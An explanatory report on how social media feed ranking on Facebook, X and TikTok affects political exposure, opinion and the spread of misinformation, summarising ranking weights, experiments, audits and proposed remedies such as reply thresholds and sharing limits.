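People with a chronological feed would see much less incivility but more untrustworthy content, partly because Meta cannot lower a post's rank in a strictly chronological list, which is how most of its emergency measures worked. A page that posts false stories ten times a day gets ten places in the feed, and the only ways to reduce its reach are to delete the posts or persuade people to unfollow it. Publishers would probably post more if everyone had a chronological feed, but the experiment could not measure this because so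 few people had one.

A chronological feed would also do little to expose people to more opposing views. The share of content from the other side fell slightly, from 20.7% to 18.7%, as did the share from like-minded sources. The feed depends on whom people follow, and many had built their lists of friends, groups and Pages with the help of Facebook's recommendations.

The fall of about a fifth in time spent explains why companies resist making the chronological feed the default, but it does not show that users dislike that feed. Some people might reasonably choose it because they want to spend less time on Facebook, while others may find the ranked feed more useful. Offering a choice serves both groups, provided the app keeps each person on the feed they chose.

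## X's "For You" feed: what it promotes and what it does to opinion

X offers users two feeds. "For You" ranks posts from across the platform, while "Following" has traditionally been chronological. Researchers can compare the two without X's permission, whereas the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram needed Meta's help. They can also use X's published code to see part of what raises a post's ranking in "For You".

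### The ranking formula from 2023 to 2026

X, then called Twitter, first released the feed's code in March 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how it worked. For each request, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A simple statistical model, the "light ranker", narrowed the pool. The "heavy ranker", a neural network that used several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post, then estimated the probability of each kind of response. The system scored each post by multiplying these probabilities by weights and adding the results. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5.

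In January 2026 the company released a new version, with a ranking model adapted from the language model Grok-1, according to the documentation from X. It still ranked posts by a weighted sum. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to publish updates every four weeks, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported, but the working weights appeared only on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report, lists the main ones:

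| Raises the score | Weight | Lowers the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | Reporting the post | −234 |
| Replying, quoting or sending by direct message | 5 | Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Following the author | 4 | Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Reposting | 1 | Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Liking | 0.5 | | |

The weights for likes and reposts had not changed since 2023, but the reply weight had fallen from 13.5 to 5. In the first section's example, the user has a 0.10 probability of liking post A and a 0.01 probability of replying to it, against 0.04 and 0.03 for post B. Counting only likes and replies, the 2023 weights give A a score of 0.185 and B 0.425, while the August 2026 weights give A 0.10 and B 0.17. The gap is smaller, but B stays ahead as long as the reply weight is above 1.5.

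After the release, some users calculated that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note the next day explaining that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If post B is a thousandth as likely to be reported as liked, reports lower its score by only about 0.009.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one writer's AI-assisted reading of the code, found that the reply weight rises to 20 for an original post if the user and the author follow each other. Compared with 2023, the formula therefore gives less weight to a likely argument with a stranger and more to a likely conversation with a friend. The system also limits repetition by multiplying the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and the third by 0.4375, down to a minimum of 0.25. It can also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers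 to about 15th place.

The weights keep changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of a later release, the X user Mick puts the weight of a like at 0.708 and that of "not interested" at −55.72. That penalty is larger than in August, but its size relative to a like has fallen from 86 times to 79. Mick also found new labels that can cancel the points reply-bait posts earn from replies, but could not confirm that X had switched them on. The main studies of the feed used data from 2024 or earlier, so they did not test the 2026 weights.

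### Conservative posts, activists and news

Twitter ran an early test of whether its ranking favoured one political side. Huszár and colleagues (2022) used an experiment, covering the years before Musk bought the company, that assigned users to either the ranked or the chronological feed. They measured how much more likely a set of tweets was to reach people through the ranked feed. According to Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, the ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the left in six of the seven countries studied.

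Gauthier and colleagues found a similar tilt in the United States in the summer of 2023, under Musk's ownership. As part of their experiment on opinions, several hundred participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | "For You" |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
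| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, probably because 46% of the participants were Democrats and only 21% were Republicans. But "For You" increased the conservative share much more than the liberal share. News changed the most, losing more than half its share, while activists on both sides gained. Someone who follows newspapers on X to keep up with events would see far fewer of their posts in "For You".

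*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of X from November 2024, in the weeks after the US presidential election. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to control 1,120 accounts. They wrote 14 personas, combining census data on age, sex, race and education with political types from the Pew Research Center, and gave each persona 80 accounts. Every account had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes, half in each feed. The model read each post and decided, in character, whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it.

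Compared with the chronological feed, "For You" showed these accounts more political, toxic and polarising posts. It also showed them more right-leaning posts, but not significantly more left-leaning ones overall. Both left- and right-leaning accounts saw more right-leaning posts, and right-leaning accounts saw fewer left-leaning ones, so liberals saw more of the other side and conservatives saw less.

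Morosini and colleagues fixed each persona's politics before its accounts joined X, whereas years of recommendations may already have influenced the politics that researchers measure in human users. They also changed an account's apparent age, gender or location while keeping its behaviour the same. These changes had little effect on average, but they mattered for some personas, in different directions.

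The agents are not fully realistic. A language model playing a "Committed Conservative" may behave more stereotypically than a person would, and the researchers told it to take some action at least once every five posts. The agents also chose whom to follow from X's suggestions, so X partly shaped even the chronological feed. The timing also matters because Donald Trump had just won the election and his supporters had a lot to post about.

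### Hostile posts and what users say they want

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feeds of 806 American users, along with the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

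The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. The biggest difference was in anger, at 0.47 standard deviations for all tweets and 0.75 for political ones. Readers also said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. The pattern was similar when GPT-4, rather than the participants, rated the text of the tweets.

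Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so their behaviour suggests they prefer it. To measure stated preferences, Milli and colleagues asked participants after each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, people rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated the ranked political tweets lower (by 0.18). On politics, the ranked feed showed people angry posts they said they would rather not see.

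Milli and colleagues simulated a possible remedy, ranking tweets by what people say they want. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then kept the top ten. The new list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat would see fewer Republicans insulting Democrats, but about as many Democrats insulting Republicans. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided.

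This result may partly reflect how few tweets there were to choose from. Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so there may have been few polite posts from the other side for people to approve of. A platform with thousands of candidate tweets could find more of these posts. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, which greatly reduced hostile posts without increasing the share from the reader's own side.

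The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. More importantly, the feelings people reported right after reading a tweet may not last. The study shows that the feed selected tweets that made people irritated with their political opponents, but it can't show whether a month of such tweets would make anyone more hostile.

### Values and replies

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feed with people's broader values. In September and October 2024, 715 American X users answered a questionnaire covering 19 values, such as caring for others, tradition and security. The researchers then used a language model to classify which values each post in participants' feeds expressed. They looked only at posts from accounts that participants followed, and measured which of these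 the ranking was more likely to show.

They used rank correlation, which runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relationship) to −1 (the reverse order). If someone ranks four values in the order caring, nature, tradition and security, and the feed promotes them in the order security, caring, nature and tradition, the correlation is −0.2.

Participants tended to follow accounts whose posts expressed values similar to their own (a correlation of 0.30). Their values had a weak negative correlation (−0.15) with those the ranking promoted, whereas a feed that simply reflected people's values would have a positive one. The feed boosted posts about security, tradition and following rules, and held back posts about caring, dependability and nature.

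| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they thought the ranking promoted | 0.03 | 0.16 |

In a second study, the figure for promoted posts was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The evidence is therefore stronger for a difference between the parties than for the claim that the feed works against everyone's values. A separate study, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), let users choose which values their feed should favour and found no correlation between the resulting order of posts and X's.

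Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but sometimes reply in order to argue. If the ranking counts an angry reply as a sign of interest, it will show the user more posts that make them angry. Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions recorded, but the 2023 formula gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like.

A rough calculation shows that the reply weight could matter. Suppose that 68 of every 1,000 interactions are replies, the rest are likes, and the model predicts both accurately. With the 2023 weights, replies contribute 68 × 13.5 = 918 points and likes contribute 932 × 0.5 = 466, so replies supply about two-thirds of the total. With the August 2026 reply weight of 5 and the same like weight, replies supply about 42%.

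The evidence that replies caused the mismatch is weak. The researchers recorded 961 labelled interactions from 149 people, so if 6.8% of those were replies, there were only about 65. They also observed the replies without changing anyone's behaviour, and they say the explanation still needs a causal test. In an interview for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026), Epstein said another possible explanation is that X simply has more right-wing posts. If the feed promotes tradition and security to everyone, it will be a poor match for people who care less about those values, even if they never reply to anything.

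The audit by Morosini and colleagues adds to the doubt, because its accounts could not write replies and their feeds still tilted to the right. So a user's own arguments are not necessary for the tilt, although the model could have learned from other people's arguments.

A feed that matches people's values isn't necessarily better, either. Someone who cares about nature may want to know about a plan to drill for oil and argue with its supporters. The team has built a browser extension that re-ranks X by users' stated values, but Epstein warns that it could end up echoing their tastes, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Milli and colleagues ran into the same problem when they ranked by stated preferences.

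### Seven weeks with the ranking on or off

To test whether the feed changes opinions, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The survey company YouGov recruited the participants and paid them to stay on their assigned feed. The study was completed by 4,965 people, and about 85% said they had mostly or always stayed on that feed.

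Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using "For You", the default, and 24% the chronological feed. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching in either direction, by comparing people who switched with those who began on the same feed and stayed. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had tested only the switch from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one.

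| Difference in percentage points | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities that match Republicans' | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

The priorities in the first row were issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. All the changes from switching the ranking on were statistically significant, while none from switching it off were. On a single measure combining all the questions on policy and current events, switching the ranking on shifted views by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each side.

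These results don't contradict each other, because people can change their minds about an issue without changing parties. Party loyalty is often decades old, whereas most Americans had only recently begun to form an opinion of Zelensky. The lack of an effect on affective polarisation fits the null results at Meta. It may mean that the momentary dislike Milli and colleagues recorded fades, or that the chronological feed provokes enough of it to keep hostility at the same level. These null results don't rule out an effect from other changes to the feed, since one experiment that re-ranked X posts did change affective polarisation.

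Only 1,206 participants began on the chronological feed, so the estimates for switching on the "For You" feed are imprecise. The confidence interval for policy priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points, so the true effect could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate. The combined measure is more convincing because it doesn't depend on selecting individual questions. If the feed had no effect, a result that large would occur only about four times in 1,000.

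The evidence that opinion did not shift back is stronger, because 3,759 participants began on "For You". Switching the ranking off moved opinion by 0.017 standard deviations on the combined measure, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04. A return towards liberal views as large as the original shift would have shown up clearly.

The two groups might have reacted differently to the same change. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for these differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. Random assignment shows that "For You" changed the opinions of people who had previously avoided it, but not what the feed had already done to the larger group who were using it.

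The people whose opinions changed were mostly Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare parties reliably. Switching from the chronological feed to "For You" raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, whose views hardly changed, but only from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend simply on the number of conservative posts people saw. Republicans and independents may have been readier to believe what they read, or the kind of conservative post may have mattered more than the amount.

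### The accounts people kept following

Gauthier and colleagues think the ranking had a lasting effect because it changed whom people followed. "For You" shows posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, including those of conservative activists. A user who likes one of these posts may follow its author and then keep seeing that author's posts in the chronological feed after switching the ranking off.

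The researchers tested this by collecting the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The increase was largest for conservative activists' accounts, and follows of liberal accounts and news outlets did not change significantly. Switching the ranking off did not change whom people followed.

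These follows changed the chronological feed. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to "For You" contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. An experiment that turns ranking off therefore compares the ranked feed with a chronological feed that ranking has already influenced. The same may be true of the Meta experiments, although Facebook users tend to follow people they know.

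Some steps have weaker evidence than others. The increase in conservative follows was measured in only 556 people, who began on the chronological feed and shared their account names. New follows also probably don't explain all of the change in opinion, because the share of people with an unfavourable view of Zelensky rose by 7.4 points, while the share following any conservative account rose by only 3.7. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have added more, but others probably changed their minds because of posts they saw in "For You", without following anyone new.

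The experiment also didn't switch anyone's ranking on and then off again, so Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence by comparing one group that switched to "For You" with another that switched away from it. A direct test would move people to "For You" for seven weeks, return them to the chronological feed and ask about their opinions some months later. If the accounts they newly followed explain the persistence, people who unfollowed those accounts on returning should drift back towards their old views, while people who kept them should not. Randomly assigning who unfollows would make the comparison fair.

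### Objective, supply or owner

The political tilt could come from the engagement objective, from the supply of posts or from Musk. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes accusations that Musk increased his own reach and that of people who share his views. Before he bought the company, Republicans complained that Twitter restricted them. But Huszár and colleagues found an advantage for the right under the previous owners, so Musk can't be the only cause. Nobody has measured the tilt in the same way before and after the purchase, so it is unknown whether he increased it.

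The main published weights apply to actions, such as liking and replying, and not to parties or ideologies. An explicit preference for conservatives would therefore have to be somewhere else, possibly in the filters, the model's training data or code that X has not released. Leibniz-HBI doubts that publishing part of the code will settle such accusations, because it is unclear what role the Grok model plays in choosing posts.

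Ranking posts by predicted engagement can create a political tilt that nobody intended. If conservative posts draw more responses, this ranking will promote them. In the 2023 data, the average post in "For You" had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so the ranking favoured popular posts. The best test of this explanation would compare liberal and conservative posts with the same predicted engagement. If the ranking treated them equally, the tilt would come from the predictions. Only X has the predictions for real users, and the data it published for experiments are synthetic.

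The effect of the ranking is hard to separate from the mix of posts available on X, because "For You" includes posts by strangers. The participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study leaned Democratic, and their chronological feeds contained about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. If posts on X as a whole were more conservative than those feeds, adding strangers' posts at random would make the feeds more conservative. The same could be true of the left-leaning accounts in Morosini and colleagues' audit.

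Epstein and colleagues' study avoids this problem because it covers only posts by accounts that people already followed. The ranking still favoured posts about tradition and security over posts about caring and nature. This is evidence that ranking has an effect beyond the supply of posts, although posts about tradition aren't necessarily politically conservative.

Now that replies carry less weight in the ranking, the mismatch that Epstein and colleagues found among Democrats in 2024 should be smaller if replies to disagreeable posts caused it. It should have changed much less if the cause is a large supply of right-wing posts. Repeating the study could test this, but X has replaced the whole ranking model since 2024, so a smaller mismatch would not by itself show that the reply weight was responsible. X could settle the question by randomly assigning users to different reply weights and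 publishing the results.

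## How false news spreads on Twitter, Facebook and TikTok

Ranking and sharing multiply each other's effects on how many people see a post, so a small change in ranking can greatly change the size of the final audience. Critics of engagement ranking worry about this most with misinformation, meaning false or misleading claims, whether or not the people spreading them know it.

### Sharing as a branching process

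Mathematicians developed the theory of branching processes to work out how family names die out. In the version for social media, each share of a post leads on average to r further shares:

r = people who see each share × probability that each of them shares it

If r is below 1, the chain eventually dies out. The average number of sharers, including the original poster, is then:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

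Suppose 50 people see each share of a false story, and 1.8% of them share it. Each share then leads to 0.9 more on average (r = 0.9), and the story ends with an average of 10 sharers, including the first poster. If a ranking change shows each share to 10% more people, r rises to 0.99 and the average to 100. If r is above 1, a story can keep spreading until it runs out of new people to reach. Outcomes vary widely around these averages. With r at 0.9, about 40% of such stories would get no shares after the first post, and a few would get hundreds.

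For real posts, r is usually much further from 1. *Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes* (Luo, Hu and Sun, 2026) studied posts about a talent show, a film and a fatal case of self-defence on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. After the first few rounds of forwarding, each forward led to between 0.57 and 0.75 more. Showing posts to 10% more people would raise the average total from 4 to 5.7 if r were 0.75, but only from 2.3 to 2.7 if r were 0.57. Extra exposure therefore matters most for the few posts that people are already keen to pass on. Original posts also drew far more forwards than reposts did, so using a single value of r is a simplification.

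### Broadcasts, chains and TikTok's test audiences

A post can also become popular through a broadcast, in which many people get it directly from one account. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) traced about a billion cascades on Twitter from 2011 and 2012, each starting with a link to a video, picture, news story or petition. The average cascade had 1.3 people in it, and only about one in 4,000 reached 100.

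The study measured each cascade's structural virality, the average number of steps between any two accounts in it, to tell broadcasts from person-to-person spread. A pure broadcast scores about 2, because two people who shared from the same account are two steps apart. Even picture and video cascades with 10,000 reposts or more had a median score below 3. Most posts that seemed to have "gone viral" got much of their audience from a single account with a large following.

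On TikTok, a video can reach a large audience even if its creator has no followers and nobody shares it. The app's main feed, For You, consists almost entirely of recommended videos, whether or not the viewer follows their creators. The software can show a new video to a small test audience, measure how many people watch it to the end, and show it to a larger audience if enough of them do.

As an invented example, suppose the software promotes any video that at least 42% of a test audience finish. A video that 40% of all users would finish has about a 30% chance of passing by luck with a test audience of 200, but only about a 4% chance with 2,000. Luck therefore matters most in the early rounds, when test audiences are smaller. A false video that holds people's attention could spread through these rounds without leaving a chain of shares for researchers to trace. The main studies of false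 news cascades cover Twitter and Facebook, so their results may not apply to TikTok.

### True and false news on Twitter

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) made the best-known comparison, in *The spread of true and false news online*. They searched Twitter from 2006 to 2017 for replies that linked to any of six fact-checking sites, then traced the tweet each reply answered and all its retweets. This gave them about 126,000 cascades involving about 3 million people. The fact-checkers agreed on their verdicts at least 95% of the time.

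True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false-news cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False political news reached 20,000 people nearly three times as fast as other false news reached 10,000.

After allowing for differences between the original posters' accounts, Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. Influential accounts don't explain the difference, because people who spread false stories had fewer followers and tweeted less. Bots don't explain it either, because they sped up true and false news about equally. The researchers suspect that novelty is part of the reason. False stories were less similar than true ones to the tweets users had seen in the previous 60 days, and they drew replies that expressed more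 surprise and disgust.

A 70% difference in sharing can produce a much larger difference in audience. In the earlier example, 1.8% of viewers shared the false story. If 1.06% share a true story, its r is 0.53 and it ends with 2.1 sharers on average, compared with 10 for the false one.

The sample includes only stories that fact-checkers chose to investigate. Its true stories were therefore ones that somebody had doubted, and ordinary accurate news may spread differently. Three students investigated another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered, and the results were nearly identical. But software had identified these cascades as rumours, so they weren't ordinary news either.

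Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false news spreads through longer chains and more person-to-person sharing than true news. Juul and Ugander (2021) re-examined this claim in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* by comparing true and false cascades of the same size, since larger cascades usually have longer chains regardless of their content. The differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. The method can detect real differences, since cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions still had different shapes when matched by size.

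The finding that false stories reach more people than true ones still holds, but both seem to spread by much the same process, with false stories more likely to be shared at each step.

### Misinformation on Facebook in 2020

The results from Facebook are different. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) studied about a billion posts that US adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. Facebook records whose post each person clicked to reshare, whereas researchers using Twitter data have to infer who reshared from whom. The detailed data covered 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares, about 114,000 of which Meta's fact-checking partners had rated false.

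Misinformation spread more slowly than other posts, the opposite of the result on Twitter. It also moved through longer chains of users, even compared with other cascades of the same size. Individual users started 89% of the false cascades, whereas other posts spread mainly through Pages. Fewer than 1% of users produced most of the misinformation.

González-Bailón and colleagues think Facebook's own rules probably caused much of this pattern. Facebook reduced the visibility of later posts from any Page with two false posts in 90 days, or any group with three, but did not apply this policy to individual users. A Page can have millions of followers, while a user can have at most 5,000 friends. If the rules discourage Pages from posting misinformation, the remaining misinformation has to spread from friend to friend.

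The two studies also used different comparisons. Vosoughi and colleagues compared false stories with stories that fact-checkers had rated true. In the Facebook study, only about 2,000 of the large cascades had a "true" rating, so the researchers compared misinformation with everything else, including posts that made no factual claim. The Facebook result therefore doesn't show that false news spread more slowly than true news.

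### Outrage and sharing

Earlier research by William Brady and others found that emotion helps moral messages spread on social media. *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) tested whether moral outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust at apparent wrongdoing, also helps misinformation spread. The researchers classified links on Twitter and Facebook by how reliable the website was. On Twitter, the odds that a response contained outrage were 1.35 to 2.66 times as high for links to unreliable sites as for links to reliable ones, depending on the dataset. On Facebook, links to unreliable sites drew more angry reactions. On both platforms, posts that provoked more outrage got more shares, whether the source was reliable or not.

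Ranking could account for part of this association. If a feed counts angry reactions as engagement, it shows posts that provoke anger to more people, some of whom share them. The Berkman Klein Center's summary of *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024) points out that this can happen even when users are angry at an article because it is false.

In one experiment, 730 people said how likely they would be to share each of 20 headlines. They were more willing to share headlines that provoked outrage, and the difference was equally large for true and false headlines. Another 745 people judged whether the headlines were accurate, and outrage had no clear effect on how well they did.

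McLoughlin and colleagues suggest that people share outrageous stories partly to show loyalty or take a moral stand, and they can do either with a false story. If so, reminding people to think about accuracy may not stop them from sharing false ones. The experiment measured only what people said they would share. On Facebook, though, links that drew more angry reactions also got more shares from people who had not opened them. The same was true of other emotional reactions, so the pattern isn't specific to anger.

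### How much is ranking and how much is people

Ranking can't be the only reason false news spreads widely. Most of the years Vosoughi and colleagues studied came before 2016, when Twitter introduced its ranked feed, although their main results combine all the years. The headline experiment had no ranked feed, and people still preferred outrageous stories. In the 2020 election experiment, Facebook's chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources than the ranked one, though Meta's emergency measures may explain part of the difference.

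But ranking can magnify a difference that people create, even when it treats both stories identically. In the running example, the false story averages 10 sharers and the true one 2.1, a ratio of about 5 to 1. If the ranking shows both stories to 10% more people, the averages become 100 and 2.4, or about 42 to 1. The effects of people's sharing and the ranking multiply, so no fixed percentage of the gap can be attributed to either. Ranking magnifies the gap less when stories are further from sustaining themselves. If r were 0.75 for the false story and proportionally lower for the true one, the same change would raise the ratio only from 2.2 to 2.9.

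### Quick reactions and replies

Li and Gao argue that ranking treats true and false stories differently because X's score is a sum, so quick reactions can make up for a lack of considered ones. They count likes and reposts as quick, and replies and quotes (reposts with a comment) as considered, because writing takes effort. With the 2023 weights, a post with a 1% chance of a reply and a 30% chance of a like scores 0.285, the same as a post with a 2% chance of a reply and a 3% chance of a like.

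In a study of 40 million tweets about the 2024 US election, researchers labelled tweets by the credibility of the websites they linked to, then compared tweets with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33% of the replies, reposts and quotes on the average tweet linking to a low-credibility website, compared with 46% on the average tweet linking to mainstream news.

To find out what a different score would do, Li and Gao built a simulation of X's 2023 ranking. They trained a neural network to predict the four responses, converted each tweet's score into a number of views, and simulated how users would respond. They then changed only the scoring rule. The most effective change was a threshold on predicted replies and quotes, which multiplies the old score by a number between 0 and 1:

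New score = old score × 1/(1 + e^((θ − c)/s))

Here c is the part of the old score that comes from replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and s controls how gradually the penalty sets in. With θ at 1.5 and s at 0.5, two invented posts change places:

| | Replies and quotes | Likes and reposts | Old score | Multiplier | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
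| Post B | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.73 | 1.61 |

Changing the weights worked much less well. Li and Gao tried 2,083 combinations, and 74% of them increased the exposure of low-credibility tweets relative to mainstream ones. The table compares several changes with the threshold:

| Change to the additive score | Reduction in low-credibility tweets' relative exposure, as a share of the threshold's |
|---|---|
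| All weight on quotes (the best combination) | 74.6% |
| Best combination that keeps the order of posts close to X's | 24.3% |
| No weight on likes and reposts | 6.9% |
| X's weights from August 2026 | No significant change |
| Half the weight on replies | Slight increase in exposure |

Removing likes and reposts may have had so little effect because, based on the average predictions, they made up only about 14% of a low-credibility tweet's score and 12% of a mainstream tweet's. The threshold has more effect because it reduces the whole score, including the part that comes from replies.

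### Whether a reply threshold would help

In Li and Gao's data from X, the average low-credibility tweet received about a third as many impressions as the average mainstream one, so the paper doesn't show low-credibility tweets outpacing mainstream news, despite its title. Their threshold would widen this gap only slightly. At a setting of 2, it cut low-credibility tweets' share of exposure by 8%, from about 44% to 41%, judging by their figures.

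With the threshold, at least 98% of the tweets in the top fifth of the ranking also stayed there. Li and Gao cite this to reassure companies that they would not lose engagement. But people mostly see the top of a ranking, so it also suggests that many users would notice little change.

The threshold also does not pick out false claims. Li and Gao had a language model rate 400 tweets, and the rule moved those rated misleading down slightly less than the others. They got a similar result for tweets with Community Notes, X's crowd-written fact-checks. Adding a small penalty from a text classifier pushed misleading tweets down further, but they trained the classifier on only the 400 rated tweets and describe it as a proof of concept.

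The weakest assumption is that a reply is thoughtful. People on X sometimes reply to argue, and McLoughlin and colleagues found more outrage in the responses to unreliable sources. Li and Gao do have some evidence for the assumption, since longer tweets drew a larger share of replies, while angry or disgusted ones drew slightly more reposts, though the difference for angry tweets was very small. Facebook's 2018 ranking already weighted comments heavily, and political parties said that attacks were a good way to get them.

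A threshold on replies could therefore promote posts that start arguments ahead of accurate posts that people like but have no reason to answer. The simulation can't show whether people would write more argumentative posts, because its users never adapt to the new rule. Its ranking model was also trained on far less data than X's. A trial on real users would have to measure how hostile the replies were as well as how many.

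### Limits on sharing

Platforms can also slow misinformation by making all posts harder to share, which doesn't require judging which ones are true. In a branching process, this has the largest effect on the most infectious posts. In the running example, showing each share to 20% fewer people would cut the average number of sharers from 10 to 3.6 for the false story, but only from 2.1 to 1.7 for the true one.

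Messaging apps such as WhatsApp limit how many chats a user can forward a message to at once. Suppose 10% of recipients forward a message, each to nine people. Each sender then leads to an average of 0.9 new senders (r = 0.9), and the message has an average of 10 senders in total. A cap of five would lower r to 0.5 and the average total to 2 senders. But a determined user can forward the message several times, so the cap works partly by adding effort.

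*Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) studied 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook. Some required only a tap on the share button, while the Ice Bucket Challenge required people to film themselves and nominate others to do the same. Cascades that required more effort spread more slowly, but people were more likely to join when staying out had social consequences. Limits on sharing also add effort, so they may reduce casual sharing more than sharing by people who feel they have to take a side.

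If misinformation still spreads as it did in 2020, limits on long chains of reshares, like the one a Facebook data scientist proposed in 2019, should affect it more than other posts. Such limits would do little about a false claim that a celebrity sends directly to millions of followers. People can also copy and paste a post instead of resharing it, and González-Bailón and colleagues could not track those copies.

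The 2020 experiment that removed reshares from some users' feeds couldn't measure how limiting reshares for all users would affect the spread of posts, because everyone else could still reshare.

Facebook's emergency measures around the election provide some evidence on that question, because they applied across the platform. Before 9 October 2020, the average large misinformation cascade had 770 reshares. Over the next two months, when many of the measures were in force, the average fell 36% to 495. The average for political posts fell by 8%, and for all posts by 2%. When Facebook relaxed the measures in December, the misinformation average rose to 572.

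These changes are consistent with the measures having worked, but they may have other causes. The number of large misinformation cascades fell by about 90% between July and December, but the decline began months before most of the known measures. The academics asked Meta for more details about what it had done but did not receive them.

Facebook introduced what it called a "virality circuit breaker" to slow misinformation that was spreading quickly. It did so alongside many other measures, so the published data can't show how much this one achieved by itself. A similar measure might suit TikTok better than a limit on sharing, because it could keep a fast-rising video from going beyond one test audience until somebody had checked it.

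## Experiments that change what feeds rank for

Limits on sharing do not change what a feed ranks for. Researchers have also tried replacing or supplementing engagement as the ranking objective by moving hostile posts down the feed, ordering posts according to values that users choose, and favouring posts that people on both political sides approve of. A company could test any of these on its own users but has no duty to publish the results, so outside researchers have found ways to change feeds without the company's help.

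### Re-ranking inside the browser

When someone opens X in a desktop browser, X sends the browser a ranked batch of posts. A browser extension, a small program that the user installs, can reorder the posts before the browser displays them. LinkedIn re-ranks job candidates in a similar way, but an extension lets people outside the company do the re-ranking. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used such an extension to test the effect of hostile political posts. *Science* published a revised version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

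The extension worked in four steps:

1. It sent each batch of posts from the user's "For You" feed to the researchers' server.
2. Software picked out the political posts, and a language model checked each one for eight signs of hostility or contempt for democracy. These included animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to any cooperation between the parties.
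3. The server labelled a post as hostile if it showed at least four of the eight signs.
4. The extension displayed the feed in a new order. For one group of users it moved hostile posts far down, and for another it inserted extra ones.

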